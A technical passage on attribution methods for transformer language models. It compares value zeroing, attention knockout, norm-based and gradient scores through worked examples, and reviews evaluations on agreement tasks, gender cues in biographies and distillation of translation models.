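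Later work has looked at what the compensating components do. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. With each removal, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copied words had less effect, until their suppression was almost gone by the tenth removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent self-repair comes from weakened suppression of this kind. In the unaltered model, some heads lower the answer's logit in proportion to how strongly others raise it. When the heads that raise it are removed, this suppression disappears too, so the logit falls less than expected even though no component has taken over their function. This explains the weakening suppression in Pythia better than it explains the growing contribution of the backup heads.

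The amount of repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed one head during fine-tuning on a task where the model must pick the right name. Self-repair for this head rose roughly linearly until it changed abruptly. If a knockout does less damage after fine-tuning, the model may therefore have become better at compensating rather than less reliant on the blocked part.

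These experiments removed heads and layers, not attention edges, so they do not show how much repair follows a typical knockout. The mechanism should still apply, because all later components can still respond to a knockout. Value zeroing measures the change at the end of the same layer, before later layers can repair it, although normalisation and the feed-forward network in that layer can already offset part of it.

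### What a null result licenses

If blocking a set of edges leaves the prediction unchanged, the model did not need those edges for those inputs, given everything else it could still use. Information may still have passed along them, and the source token may still be important. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that models are more likely to be robust to the removal of more important components. If so, a small effect is weak evidence of a small role.

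If blocking attention to a source token does not change the prediction, blocking more paths can rule out more explanations. Blocking the edges between the source and the target in every layer rules out the target reading the source directly at another layer. Stopping all later tokens from reading the source also rules out relays through other tokens. If the prediction still does not change, either the source is irrelevant, another token duplicates its information, or later components repair the loss. Removing likely duplicates together and measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the block can help separate these explanations.

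To interpret a null result, we also need enough data and evidence that the intervention can reduce performance in some cases. In π0.5, stopping the action tokens from attending to the images cut success on the Goal tasks to 4 per cent, which shows that the method could detect a route the model needed. The difference between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent is one attempt in 200. With 200 attempts, a true drop of about three percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

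## What norm-based and gradient scores compute instead

Exact interventions are slow. To measure how each token's value vector in each layer affects the model's answer, a researcher has to zero the vectors one at a time, rerunning the altered layer and every layer above it. For a text of 20 tokens and a model of 12 layers, this takes 1,560 layer runs, equivalent to 130 passes through the whole model. Norm-based and gradient-based scores need only one or a few passes. A norm-based score is the length of a vector the model has already computed, while a gradient-based score uses derivatives to predict an intervention's effect. Both have a precise relation to value zeroing, which shows where they can replace it.

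### Norm-based scores leave out the later steps

For one head $h$, the norm-based score that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 is the length of the weighted value vector after the output matrix:

$$N_{ij}^h = \|\alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h W_O^h\|$$

Zeroing $v_j$ in this head alone subtracts exactly this vector from the attention output $o_i$. The Euclidean distance between the old and new outputs is therefore

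$$\|o_i - o_i^{\neg j,h}\| = N_{ij}^h$$

The residual connection does not affect this equality, because it adds the same $x_i$ to both outputs. The norm-based score is therefore the value-zeroing score for one head, using Euclidean distance and measured before normalisation and the feed-forward network. In the three-token example, the norm-based scores for S, A and B are 0.08, 0.30 and 0.20.

Several heads can break the match. Value zeroing normally acts on all heads at once, so the change is the length of a sum of vectors, which cannot exceed the sum of their lengths:

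$$\Big\|\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h W_O^h\Big\| \le \sum_h N_{ij}^h$$

If a source token contributes $(0.5, 0)$ through one head and $(-0.4, 0)$ through another, the lengths of the two contributions add up to 0.9, but zeroing both value vectors changes the output by only 0.1. Adding the contributions before taking the length removes this discrepancy.

The residual connection starts to matter once cosine distance replaces Euclidean distance. Write $y = x_i + o_i$ for the vector after the residual connection and $\delta$ for the contribution of the source token. If $\delta$ is short compared with $y$, then

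$$1 - \cos(y, y - \delta) \approx \frac{\|\delta_\perp\|^2}{2\|y\|^2}$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ at right angles to $y$. A long residual vector makes $y$ long and shrinks every cosine distance in the row, while the norm-based scores stay the same. Direction also matters. In the example, 0.27 of A's 0.30 is at right angles to the output, compared with only 0.09 of B's 0.20. This is the main reason why A's cosine distance is five times B's, although its norm-based score is only one and a half times as large.

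Layer normalisation can cancel a contribution completely. Suppose the vector before normalisation is $(4, 0, -4)$ and one source token supplied $(2, 0, -2)$ of it. The norm-based score for this token is 2.8. But removing the token leaves $(2, 0, -2)$, which gives the same result after normalisation as the original vector, because normalisation divides by the spread of the entries and the removal halved both the vector and its spread. A method that keeps the spread at its original value would instead attribute half of the normalised vector to the token.

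### A threshold in the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network can disrupt the ranking completely. It consists of many units, and a typical unit stays at or near zero until some combination of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose the layer in the three-token example now has one such unit,

$$f = 10 \max(0,\ y_2 - 1.1)$$

where $y_2$ is the second entry of $y$. With all source tokens in place, $y_2$ is 1.20 and the unit's value is 1.0. Suppose also that the network writes this value into a third entry of the layer output, which was zero before. The table compares the scores, with the gradient estimates explained further below.

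| Source token | Norm-based score | Change in the unit after zeroing | Gradient estimate of this change | Cosine distance at the end of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.20 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.20 |

A contributes only to the first entry, so removing it does not affect the unit. Removing B lowers $y_2$ to 1.00, below the threshold, which switches the unit off. B's share of the value-zeroing row rises from 15 to 94 per cent, although neither its attention weight nor its value vector has changed. The norm-based score still ranks A first because it is computed from the vector that enters the feed-forward network and cannot reflect what the network does with it.

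The norm-based score measures exactly what a head's output consists of and takes almost no extra computation. It is also an adequate substitute for measuring the change at the end of the layer when the source tokens' contributions differ in size by far more than the later steps can alter. Checking this on a sample of texts requires some exact reruns.

### Methods that include more of the layer

Several later methods extend the norm-based score to more of the layer. In a 2021 follow-up, Kobayashi's group added the residual connection and the first normalisation. GlobEnc (Modarressi et al., 2022) and ALTI (Ferrando et al., 2022) build on this version and combine the layers by rollout. DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) instead carries each token's contribution from layer to layer as a separate vector.

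| Method | What it measures | Residual and first normalisation | Feed-forward network | Second normalisation | Combining layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi 2020 | Length | No | No | No | None |
| Kobayashi 2021 | Length | Yes | No | No | None |
| GlobEnc | Length | Yes | No | Yes | Rollout |
| ALTI | Manhattan distance to the attention block's output | Yes | No | No | Rollout |
| DecompX | Separate contribution vectors | Yes | Linear approximation | Yes | Passes the vectors on |
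| Value zeroing | Change after removal | Yes | Exact | Yes | None, or rollout |

ALTI replaces length with Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' entries. It measures the distance between each token's contribution and the whole output of the attention block, and a smaller distance means a larger contribution. In the three-token example, the distances are 1.90 for S, 2.12 for A and 1.62 for B, so B ranks first even without the feed-forward unit. A's contribution is longer but opposes the residual vector, whose first entry is negative, while B's points the same way as the output. Cosine-based value zeroing treats direction in almost the opposite way, giving a low score to a token that only lengthens the output. Two methods that include the same components can therefore rank the tokens differently.

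DecompX replaces a feed-forward unit's curve with a straight line through zero and the unit's actual operating point. The unit in the example is above its threshold, so this line has the same slope as the unit itself. If the threshold is counted separately, the unit's value of 1.0 divides into 10 from the residual vector, 2.0 from B and −11 from the threshold. The parts sum correctly, but B's 2.0 is twice what the unit loses when B is removed. A part's contribution matches the effect of removing it only when every step between the part and the output is linear.

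The choice of components also affects conclusions about whole models. The 2021 finding that the residual connection and normalisation cancel much of BERT's mixing depends on a ratio comparing the size of what the residual connection carries with the size of what comes from other tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual vector dominates this ratio and, after the first layer, already contains information from other tokens. The two positions are compatible because each layer can add little compared with what it carries over, while the additions accumulate over many layers.

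### Gradient times value

Gradient-based scores require a single number to explain, such as the logit of the predicted word or the value of one unit. Call this number $F$, and let $g_i$ be its gradient with respect to the head output $z_i$. The gradient lists how fast $F$ changes as each entry of $z_i$ changes. Because $z_i$ is the sum of the weighted value vectors, a small change in $v_j$ reaches $F$ through every token that attends to $j$:

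$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, g_i$$

Zeroing the value vector moves it by $-v_j$. If $F$ kept changing at the same rate all the way, the effect would be

$$F^{\neg j} - F \approx -\,v_j \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial v_j} = -\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j)$$

Gradient times value is thus the first-order estimate of value zeroing's effect on $F$. For a single receiving token, only that token's term remains. The attention weights of the same layer stay fixed, as in value zeroing, because value vectors do not affect them.

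For the unit in the example, $g_i$ is $(0, 10)$. The estimate for B is $-0.05 \times 10 \times 4 = -2.0$, but the unit actually falls by only 1.0, because it reaches zero when half of B's contribution is gone and cannot fall further. The gradient contains no information about this threshold. The estimate can also be too small. If the threshold were 1.3, the unit would be off and its gradient zero, so the estimate would be zero for every token. Yet removing a token that contributed −0.2 to $y_2$ would raise $y_2$ to 1.40 and the unit to 1.0.

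Without the value vector, the gradient measures what Geva and colleagues call *sensitivity*, how strongly $F$ responds to a small change in an input. They distinguish this from *salience*, approximately how much that input contributes to $F$. For one head and one receiving token, the gradient with respect to $v_j$ is $\alpha_{ij} g_i$. Since $g_i$ is the same for all source tokens, ranking them by gradient length gives the same order as ranking them by attention weight. In the example, S has the longest gradient, at 8.0, compared with 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, although zeroing S has no effect on the unit. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* makes a similar objection to earlier work by Brunner, Pascual and colleagues, who used gradients between token vectors to analyse how tokens interact. Those gradients leave out how large the input vector is.

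Gradients approximate value zeroing's score poorly. The score is the cosine distance from the original output, which is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. The slope at a smooth minimum is zero, so the first-order estimate of the score is zero for every source token. A researcher can instead estimate the change in the whole output vector and take its length, but this requires a separate derivative calculation for each source token, which saves little computation over rerunning the layer.

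Gradient times value saves a lot of compute when $F$ is one number. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every value vector in every head and layer, and takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Including the forward pass, the 20-token example needs the equivalent of about three forward passes instead of 130. Gradient times value is therefore a reasonable substitute for zeroing when searching many tokens, heads and layers for the few that matter to a particular answer, provided that the researcher then zeroes those few exactly.

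### A gradient estimate of knockout

A knockout changes the head output by $-\alpha_{ij}(v_j - \bar{v})$, where $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of the other value vectors. Multiplying this change by $g_i$ gives the corresponding first-order estimate:

$$F^{\text{block}} - F \approx -\alpha_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - \bar{v})$$

For S in the example, the estimate is +8.0, which is exactly how much the unit rises, because the unit stays above its threshold. Zeroing S leaves the unit unchanged. The same gradient can therefore produce opposite rankings, depending on which intervention it is used to approximate.

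It would be a mistake to read the effect of a knockout directly from the derivative with respect to the attention score. That derivative is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}(1 - \alpha_{ij})\; g_i \cdot (v_j - \bar{v})$$

so the estimated knockout effect is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_{ij})$, with the sign reversed. At an attention weight of 0.99, it is a hundred times larger. The softmax is then saturated: a small change in the score barely moves the weights, while blocking the edge moves nearly all the weight elsewhere. According to Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, Edin and colleagues consider this saturation a major reason why gradient scores fail in language models. Their method, GIM, computes the gradient as if the softmax were flatter, which makes the derivative less likely to vanish.

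### The gradient of a whole representation

Most gradient-based scores differentiate with respect to the token's vector $x_j$ instead of its value vector. Gradient × Input multiplies this gradient by $x_j$. Since $x_j$ also produces the key, a change in it alters the attention weights as well as the content. For one head, one receiving token $i$ other than $j$, and no offsets, the result is

$$x_j \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j) + \alpha_{ij}\, s_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - z_i)$$

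The first term is gradient times value. The second comes from the key, and it can be large even for a token with no content. Suppose the attention scores of S, A and B are 3.00, 1.33 and 0.23, which produce the weights in the example. For the unit's value, Gradient × Input then gives −4.8 for S, −0.4 for A and 2.4 for B. The result for S has twice the magnitude of B's, and all of it comes from the key.

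This is not simply an error, because Gradient × Input estimates the effect of removing the token's entire vector, while value zeroing removes only its content. Setting S's whole vector to zero would lower its attention score from 3 to 0, give the other tokens much more attention, and raise the unit by 6.3. Gradient × Input predicts a rise of 4.8, a fair approximation for so large a change. When $F$ lies several layers up, $x_j$ also acts through its own query and residual connection, which shape the vector that later layers read.

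The gradient baselines in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* are of this broader kind. They differentiate the correct word's score with respect to every token's vector at each layer. Any disagreement with value zeroing may come from the linear approximation, but the two methods also remove different things and measure the effect in different places.

Relevance patching (RelP), by Jafari and colleagues, comes closer to value zeroing. It treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, which removes the key term and the paths through the queries. It also holds the layer normalisation scale constant, as in the normalisation example above, and uses linear approximations for other nonlinear steps. AttnLRP, a related method by Achtibat and colleagues, instead gives half the credit to the attention weights and half to the values. RelP is therefore the more natural choice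 for estimating the effect of lost content. However, it keeps the attention weights fixed in every layer, whereas exact value zeroing allows those in later layers to change.

### Attribution patching and Integrated Gradients

Attribution patching extends the estimate to replacement values other than zero. If $h$ is any internal vector, $h(b)$ is its value in the original text and $h(s)$ its value in a counterpart text, the score is

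$$\big(h(b) - h(s)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\bigg|_{b}$$

Attribution patching estimates how much $F$ would fall if a researcher inserted $h(s)$ into the original run. If $h$ is a value vector and the replacement is zero, the score is gradient times value. If the replacement comes from one of the rewritten biographies that Amirzadeh and colleagues used, the score is the first-order estimate of value patching. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all vectors together, while exact patching needs a separate run for each replacement. As Arora and colleagues note, attribution patching is mathematically the same as Gradient × Input, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability rediscovered and renamed.

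Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan and colleagues, reduces the error from thresholds by averaging the gradient over many points between the replacement and the original. If only B's value vector changes, from zero to its normal value, the unit in the example is off for the first half of the path and on for the second. The average gradient therefore predicts a change of exactly 1.0. Five evenly spaced points, three of them above the threshold, give an estimate of 1.2, and ten give 1.0. Each point requires another backward pass. Arora and colleagues used 5, 10 or 30 points in their tests of heads and feed-forward blocks. They also tested Expected Gradients, which takes one random point for each text and relies on averaging over many texts.

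Integrated Gradients normally moves all inputs along the path together, so it does not measure the effect of removing one token while the others stay in place. Suppose two tokens each supply a signal of 1, and the model's output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either token does not change the output, because the other is enough to keep it at 1. The gradient at the original input is also zero. Integrated Gradients gives each token 0.5, because the output depends on both during the first half of the path. This score is useful for finding redundant sources that zeroing one token at a time would miss, but it does not correctly predict the effect of zeroing either token alone.

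The scores of Integrated Gradients add up to the difference in output between the replacement and the original, a property called completeness. The individual scores can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Arora and colleagues cite this result as a limitation of Integrated Gradients.

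For vectors inside the network, a common version multiplies the total difference in the vector by the average gradient, although the vector may not change at a constant rate as the input changes. The correct calculation multiplies each small step in the vector by the gradient at that step. Arora and colleagues report that the two versions agreed closely on their benchmark, so this shortcut probably matters less than the choice of replacement.

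### A gradient check on fact recall

Geva and colleagues used gradients alongside interventions to study fact recall. They multiplied the vector at each position and layer, entry by entry, by the gradient of the predicted word's logit. They then divided the length of each result by the layer's total so that the scores in each layer summed to one.

For "Beats Music is owned by", the subject tokens stayed relevant until deep into the network, while "owned" mattered only in the first few layers. The last position gained relevance steadily and ended with nearly all of the score, as it must in a decoder-only model. Averages over the dataset showed the same pattern, with the subject relevant for about two thirds of the model's depth and the other tokens for the first few layers.

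The researchers present this as support for the results of the experiment in which they gave later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer. Doing the same with the non-subject tokens lowered the extraction rate less. Most of the processing these tokens needed seemed to happen in the first layer. In GPT-2, the extraction rate was only 0.05 when later layers received the tokens' input vectors, but 0.59 when they received the vectors from after the first layer. The gradient scores likewise suggest that the non-subject tokens are ready early and the subject later.

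The gradient scores also fit the order in the knockouts, where the non-subject tokens mattered before the subject did, but Geva and colleagues did not measure how closely the two methods agreed. A gradient at layer 20 covers all the later effects of the vector at that position, including those through other tokens, while a knockout at layer 20 covers only what moves along the blocked edges. The subject's gradient score should therefore stay high until the last position has read the information and then fall, while the knockout effect should peak during the reading.

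This also offers another interpretation of a result in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, where gradient scores highlighted the cue word mainly in early layers. The paper takes this as evidence that gradients are unreliable for layer-by-layer analysis. Gradients are unsuited to measuring how much a token takes in at one layer, but the same pattern would appear if the information had moved from the cue word to the masked position. The gradient of the whole representation is better suited than value zeroing to finding which positions still hold information that the answer depends on.

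Taking the length also discards the signs. If one entry of a vector raises the logit and another lowers it by the same amount, the first-order effect of removing the vector is zero, but the length is not. A position can therefore score high in this analysis even if removing it would hardly change the logit.

### Gradient estimates against exact replacement

Arora and colleagues tested how well gradient scores identify the heads and feed-forward blocks that a model needs. They ranked the components by score, left only the highest-ranked ones unchanged and replaced the values of the others with those from a counterpart text. They then measured compactness, which is the share of cases in which the model still preferred the original answer to the counterpart's, averaged over sets of kept components of different sizes, with extra weight on small sets. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, learns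 a ranking by training on such replacements. The table gives the range of compactness over four tasks of each kind in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Ranking | Subject-verb agreement | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03–0.04 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.42–0.50 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48–0.54 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.49–0.54 | 0.49–0.52 |

On agreement, Gradient × Input, which uses a single gradient, was almost as good as methods that need more computation. Testing only on grammar would not have revealed that it was no better than chance on arithmetic, which included sums with months, weekdays and hours. Averaging gradients along a path restored most of the performance.

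On a wider set of tasks in four models, the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly to Matryoshka attribution but disagreed with it on feed-forward blocks. The agreement on heads gives some support for using gradients to select them, but it does not show that gradients correctly rank source tokens within a head, because the experiment replaced the output of whole components.

When Arora and colleagues replaced the components with zeros instead of values from a counterpart text, gradient methods that had been strong performed much worse, although AttnLRP did much better than Expected Gradients. Matryoshka attribution, which they retrained with zeros, performed well under both replacements. The gradient methods may have done worse because zeroing changes the vectors more. A counterpart text differs in a few words and leaves most vectors similar, while zeroing moves every replaced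 vector to zero, where a gradient from the original run may no longer apply. The experiment also zeroed every component outside the chosen set at once. Zeroing one token's value vector is a much smaller change, so the gradient estimate may be more accurate there, but success with counterpart texts is not enough to assume so.

An exact test of one component at a time can also miss an important component. In GPT-2, on a task where the model has to choose the right name, replacing a single attention head and Integrated Gradients both ranked one head among the least important. Matryoshka attribution, AttnLRP and methods that learn which components to keep all ranked it highly. Earlier work had identified this head as part of the circuit for the task, and backup heads may explain why replacing it alone had little effect.

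A researcher who uses gradient times value to choose which tokens to zero should therefore also zero a random sample of low-scoring tokens. Testing only the highest-ranked tokens can identify those that score high but have little effect, but it will miss any low-scoring token whose removal would push a unit across its threshold.

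## Tests on text models

Nobody knows the true contribution of one token to another, so value zeroing scores can't be checked against known correct values. Earlier studies often compared attribution scores with gradient-based ones. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that variants of gradient scores disagree considerably with one another, and recommends controlled tasks in which researchers know which word should matter. The paper tests value zeroing on grammatical agreement, where a single word determines the right answer.

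### Finding the cue word

The sentences come from BLiMP, a benchmark of minimally different English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The researchers chose five of its datasets because language models were already known to do well on them. These datasets cover agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these museums"), and between a reflexive pronoun and the word it refers to ("themselves" and "teenagers"). This gave 4,276 sentences, half for fine-tuning and half for testing.

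The researchers masked one word in each sentence and compared BERT's scores for the right and wrong forms. In "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne", the choice is between "do" and "does", and the cue word "pictures" determines which is right. BERT chose correctly in 96 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 99 per cent afterwards. The researchers tested both versions because fine-tuning on this choice makes it more certain that the model uses the cue word.

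Cue alignment measures how strongly a score highlights the cue word in the row for the masked position. Suppose a score gives "Martha" 0.5 of the row, the cue word "pictures" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.2 together. The dot product is the cue word's share, here 0.3. Average precision depends only on how the tokens rank. With one cue word, it is one divided by that word's rank, here 1/2. The sentence has 11 tokens, counting the full stop and the two markers that BERT adds, so a random score would give the cue word about 0.09 on average.

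Raw attention weights highlighted the cue word less than random scores did. The 2020 norm-based score did much better, but its 2021 extension to the residual connection and the first normalisation made BERT look unable to use the cue word. Value zeroing had the highest alignment of the context-mixing scores in every layer. Gradient-based scores highlighted the cue word only in early layers. Value zeroing had the same advantage in RoBERTa and in ELECTRA, another encoder-only model, with and without fine-tuning.

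The dot product favours value zeroing somewhat, because cosine distance exaggerates how far the strongest source token is ahead of the others. If that token is the cue word, its share rises even when the order of the tokens stays the same. But value zeroing also scored highest on average precision, which this exaggeration cannot affect. The researchers saw the same pattern across layers when they replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance or a rank correlation.

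A harder problem is the assumption that the masked position should depend on the cue word in every layer. BERT's accuracy shows that information from "pictures" reaches the masked position in some layer, but one layer may be enough, and the information may travel through another token. If so, an accurate score for the cue word would be low in most layers. High alignment throughout the model matches what a linguist would expect, so it makes value zeroing plausible, but it does not establish that the method is faithful.

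### Comparison with probing

The second test asks whether layers with high cue alignment also have more information about grammatical number at the masked position. A probing classifier, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's vectors, predicted "singular" or "plural" from the masked position's vector in each layer. The researchers measured how many bits it takes to transmit all the labels with the classifier's help, and compared this with guessing:

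$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of classes and MDL, the minimum description length, is the number of bits needed. With two classes, guessing takes one bit per example, or 2,138 bits for the test half. At a compression of 2.45, about 870 bits are enough.

The researchers then ranked BERT's layers by compression and by cue alignment, using the dot product, and correlated the two rankings:

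| Score | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Norm-based, 2020 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norm-based, 2021 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| ALTI without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation, but its lead over the 2020 norm-based score is small. The comparison covers 12 layers, and swapping two of them in the ranking can change the correlation by more than this lead.

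This test also has a deeper flaw, because compression rises steadily from layer to layer, according to the paper. Ranking the layers by compression therefore gives much the same order as numbering them, and the correlations mainly show whether cue alignment rises or falls with depth. Even a score that was just the layer number would do better on this test than value zeroing.

Compression measures the information that has accumulated at the masked position, whereas value zeroing measures what arrives in one layer. Suppose BERT copied the grammatical number of "pictures" to the masked position in layer 4 and kept it there. Compression would be high in layers 4 to 12, but an accurate mixing score would be high only in layer 4. If both measures were zero elsewhere and constant where they were high, their correlation would be 0.17. A better test would compare cue alignment with the *increase*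 in compression at each layer. The paper contains some evidence of this kind. In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and value zeroing showed higher cue alignment at the same layers.

The paper concludes from the negative correlations that gradient scores are unreliable for analysing individual layers. However, these scores measure how much the final answer depends on each position's vector. Once the information has moved from the cue word to the masked position, the answer depends less on the cue word's vector and more on the masked position's. The cue word's gradient share should therefore fall as compression rises, which would give a correlation near −1 even if both measurements were correct.

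### Comparison with deletion

In the third test, the researchers replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the right form fell, considering only the right and wrong forms. They compared this drop with each token's score for the whole model. To get these scores, they combined the layers by rollout for the context-mixing methods and used the gradients at the input for the gradient-based methods.

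Value zeroing had the highest rank correlation with the drop, 0.26 for pre-trained BERT and 0.31 for fine-tuned BERT. ALTI had 0.17 and 0.19, the 2020 norm-based score 0.19 and 0.14, and raw attention weights −0.10 and −0.07. The researchers conclude that value zeroing is more faithful than the alternatives.

These correlations look weak. Squaring 0.31 gives about 0.10, so value zeroing accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the ranks. But a high correlation may be impossible here. In an agreement sentence, deleting the cue word should matter a great deal and deleting anything else very little, so the order of the remaining tokens is mostly noise. If a score always ranked the cue word first and ordered the other tokens at random, its average correlation within a sentence of $n$ tokens would be

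$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

For 11 tokens, this is 0.25. A correlation of 0.26 or 0.31 could therefore mean that the score finds the cue word nearly every time, but ordering the other tokens well also raises the correlation. Counting how often each score ranks the cue word first would be more informative.

Deletion may also favour value zeroing over scores that remove nothing, because it is itself a removal method. Both methods remove one token at a time, so both can miss a token whose information another token duplicates. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than agreement between methods that fail in different cases. Unlike value zeroing, deletion lets the attention weights change, which the paper criticises in other removal methods, and it measures the effect on the answer instead of on a vector. Given these differences, a high correlation would have been more surprising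 than these modest ones.

The researchers also examined one sentence, "The pictures of some hat … scaring Marcus", with a choice between "were" and "is". Deleting "pictures" lowered the probability of "were" by 0.99. Value zeroing ranked "pictures" highest, while gradient-based scores tended to highlight "hat", a nearby singular noun that could cause an agreement error, and attention-based scores tended to highlight the marker at the start. However, a gradient can legitimately respond to "hat" if changing that word would push the model towards "is".

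The paper acknowledges that its evaluation is not definitive, because no gold standard exists for what happens inside a model. It also notes that value zeroing is specific to transformers and that the experiments covered only encoders and text. Later researchers have applied value zeroing to decoders and to texts with more than one useful word. Amirzadeh and colleagues used it to study BERT and GPT-2 and checked the results with value patching. Two papers from 2026 compare it directly with other attribution methods.

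### Several cue words in one text

A biography usually reveals a person's gender more than once, through the name, words such as "actor", and earlier pronouns. Amirzadeh and colleagues used this to test which cue a model relies on when any of several could determine the final pronoun. From a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, they selected texts with two to six cues, with 287 test texts for each number of cues and 1,435 in all. BERT predicted the pronoun correctly in 86.6 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 97.8 per cent afterwards. GPT-2, which cannot read the words after the pronoun, was correct in 66.7 and 77.9 per cent. The analysis included only texts for which the model predicted the pronoun correctly.

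In BERT, value zeroing gave the highest scores to early cues, starting in the middle layers. The pre-trained model relied mainly on the first two cues, and the fine-tuned model mainly on the first. In GPT-2, later cues contributed most, peaking near the final layer, and fine-tuning made the last cue more dominant. Since the first two cues were always the person's first and last names, the researchers also removed the last name and replaced the first with "he" or "she". The pattern stayed the same in both models, so it does not depend on the first cue being a name.

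Value patching, which replaces a cue's value vector with one from a version of the text with the opposite gender, mostly gave the same result. In BERT, the first cue had the largest effect on the probability of the right pronoun, and in GPT-2 the later ones did. The exception was GPT-2 with only two cues, where patching the first had more effect. In those texts the second cue was a last name, which provides little information about gender unless the model has memorised the person. A last name can also greatly change the receiving token's vector without affecting the pronoun, and value zeroing alone would not distinguish these two effects.

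The agreement between the two methods matters most for GPT-2, because later cues are closer to the position where it makes its prediction and might score highly just for being nearby. The researchers compared the cues with the average of all other tokens, which does not control for distance. Value patching largely controls for it, because the original and replacement vectors differ mainly in gender.

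Both methods identify the position from which the model reads gender, but they do not show which word first supplied it. By the middle of the network, the vector of a late "he" in GPT-2 may already contain information from the name at the start of the text. In BERT, the vector of the first name may also contain information from the pronouns that follow it. The researchers swapped all cues in the altered text, so a patched vector could carry the opposite gender from several of them.

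The 2020 norm-based score agreed with value zeroing in BERT, while raw attention weights and attention rollout showed no clear pattern in either model. The researchers could not test the norm-based score in GPT-2, because no implementation for decoders existed. They caution that they studied only one grammatical task and small versions of the two models.

### Training a translation model with the scores

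Another way to evaluate explanations is to test whether they help a person predict what a model will do. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the person in this test with a second model. They computed attribution maps from a trained translation model, the teacher, and gave them to an untrained model, the student. If a method captures how the teacher links the input to the output, its maps should help the student translate.

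The teachers were Marian-MT, with 74 million parameters, and mBART, with 610 million. The researchers used 220,000 sentence pairs for each language pair, translating from German, French or Arabic into English. They computed maps with eight methods from the Inseq library, including value zeroing, and combined the maps with the student's attention scores before the softmax. Multiplying the attention scores by the map worked best. The table shows the BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The last-layer version of Gradient × Input uses the encoder's final vectors instead of the input vectors.

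| Map | Marian-MT: German | French | Arabic | mBART: German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Gradient × Input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| Gradient × Input, last layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |

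Value zeroing and attention weights did about equally well with Marian-MT as the teacher. With mBART as the teacher, value zeroing did better for all three languages, most clearly for German. Random maps lowered BLEU by two to three points and nearly diagonal maps lowered it by three to four, so the gains do not come from adding just any matrix.

The gap for mBART is probably related to an attention sink. Nourbakhsh and colleagues observed that mBART's attention gave the last source token high weights for all target words. If that token has a short value vector, value zeroing would give it less weight and leave more for informative words. When the researchers added the German maps to the student's scores instead of multiplying, the attention map lowered BLEU from 26.1 to 25.0, while the value zeroing map raised it to 43.4.

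These scores do not measure ordinary translation quality, because the map can leak information about the answer. The researchers computed each map from both the source sentence and its reference translation, and the student received it at test time as well. They call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods. In a second experiment, they used the teacher's own translation as the target, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. The student's BLEU score for French rose from 53.4 without a map to 83.0 with value zeroing and 82.9 with attention weights. Attention weights scored slightly higher than value zeroing for German (75.4 against 74.2), but lower for Arabic (81.6 against 82.8). The leak remains in this experiment, because the map is computed from the translation that the student has to reproduce.

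There is further reason for doubt because the gains came from adding the maps to the student's encoder. Attention there links source words to one another, whereas each map links source words to target words. The decoder's attention to the encoder does link target words to source words, but adding value-zeroing maps there changed BLEU by only −1.1, −0.7 and +2.1 points for the three languages. The researchers suspect that the map stops matching as soon as the student's wording departs from the reference. The student's encoder may have learned to extract hints about the translation from the map rather than to attend as the teacher does.

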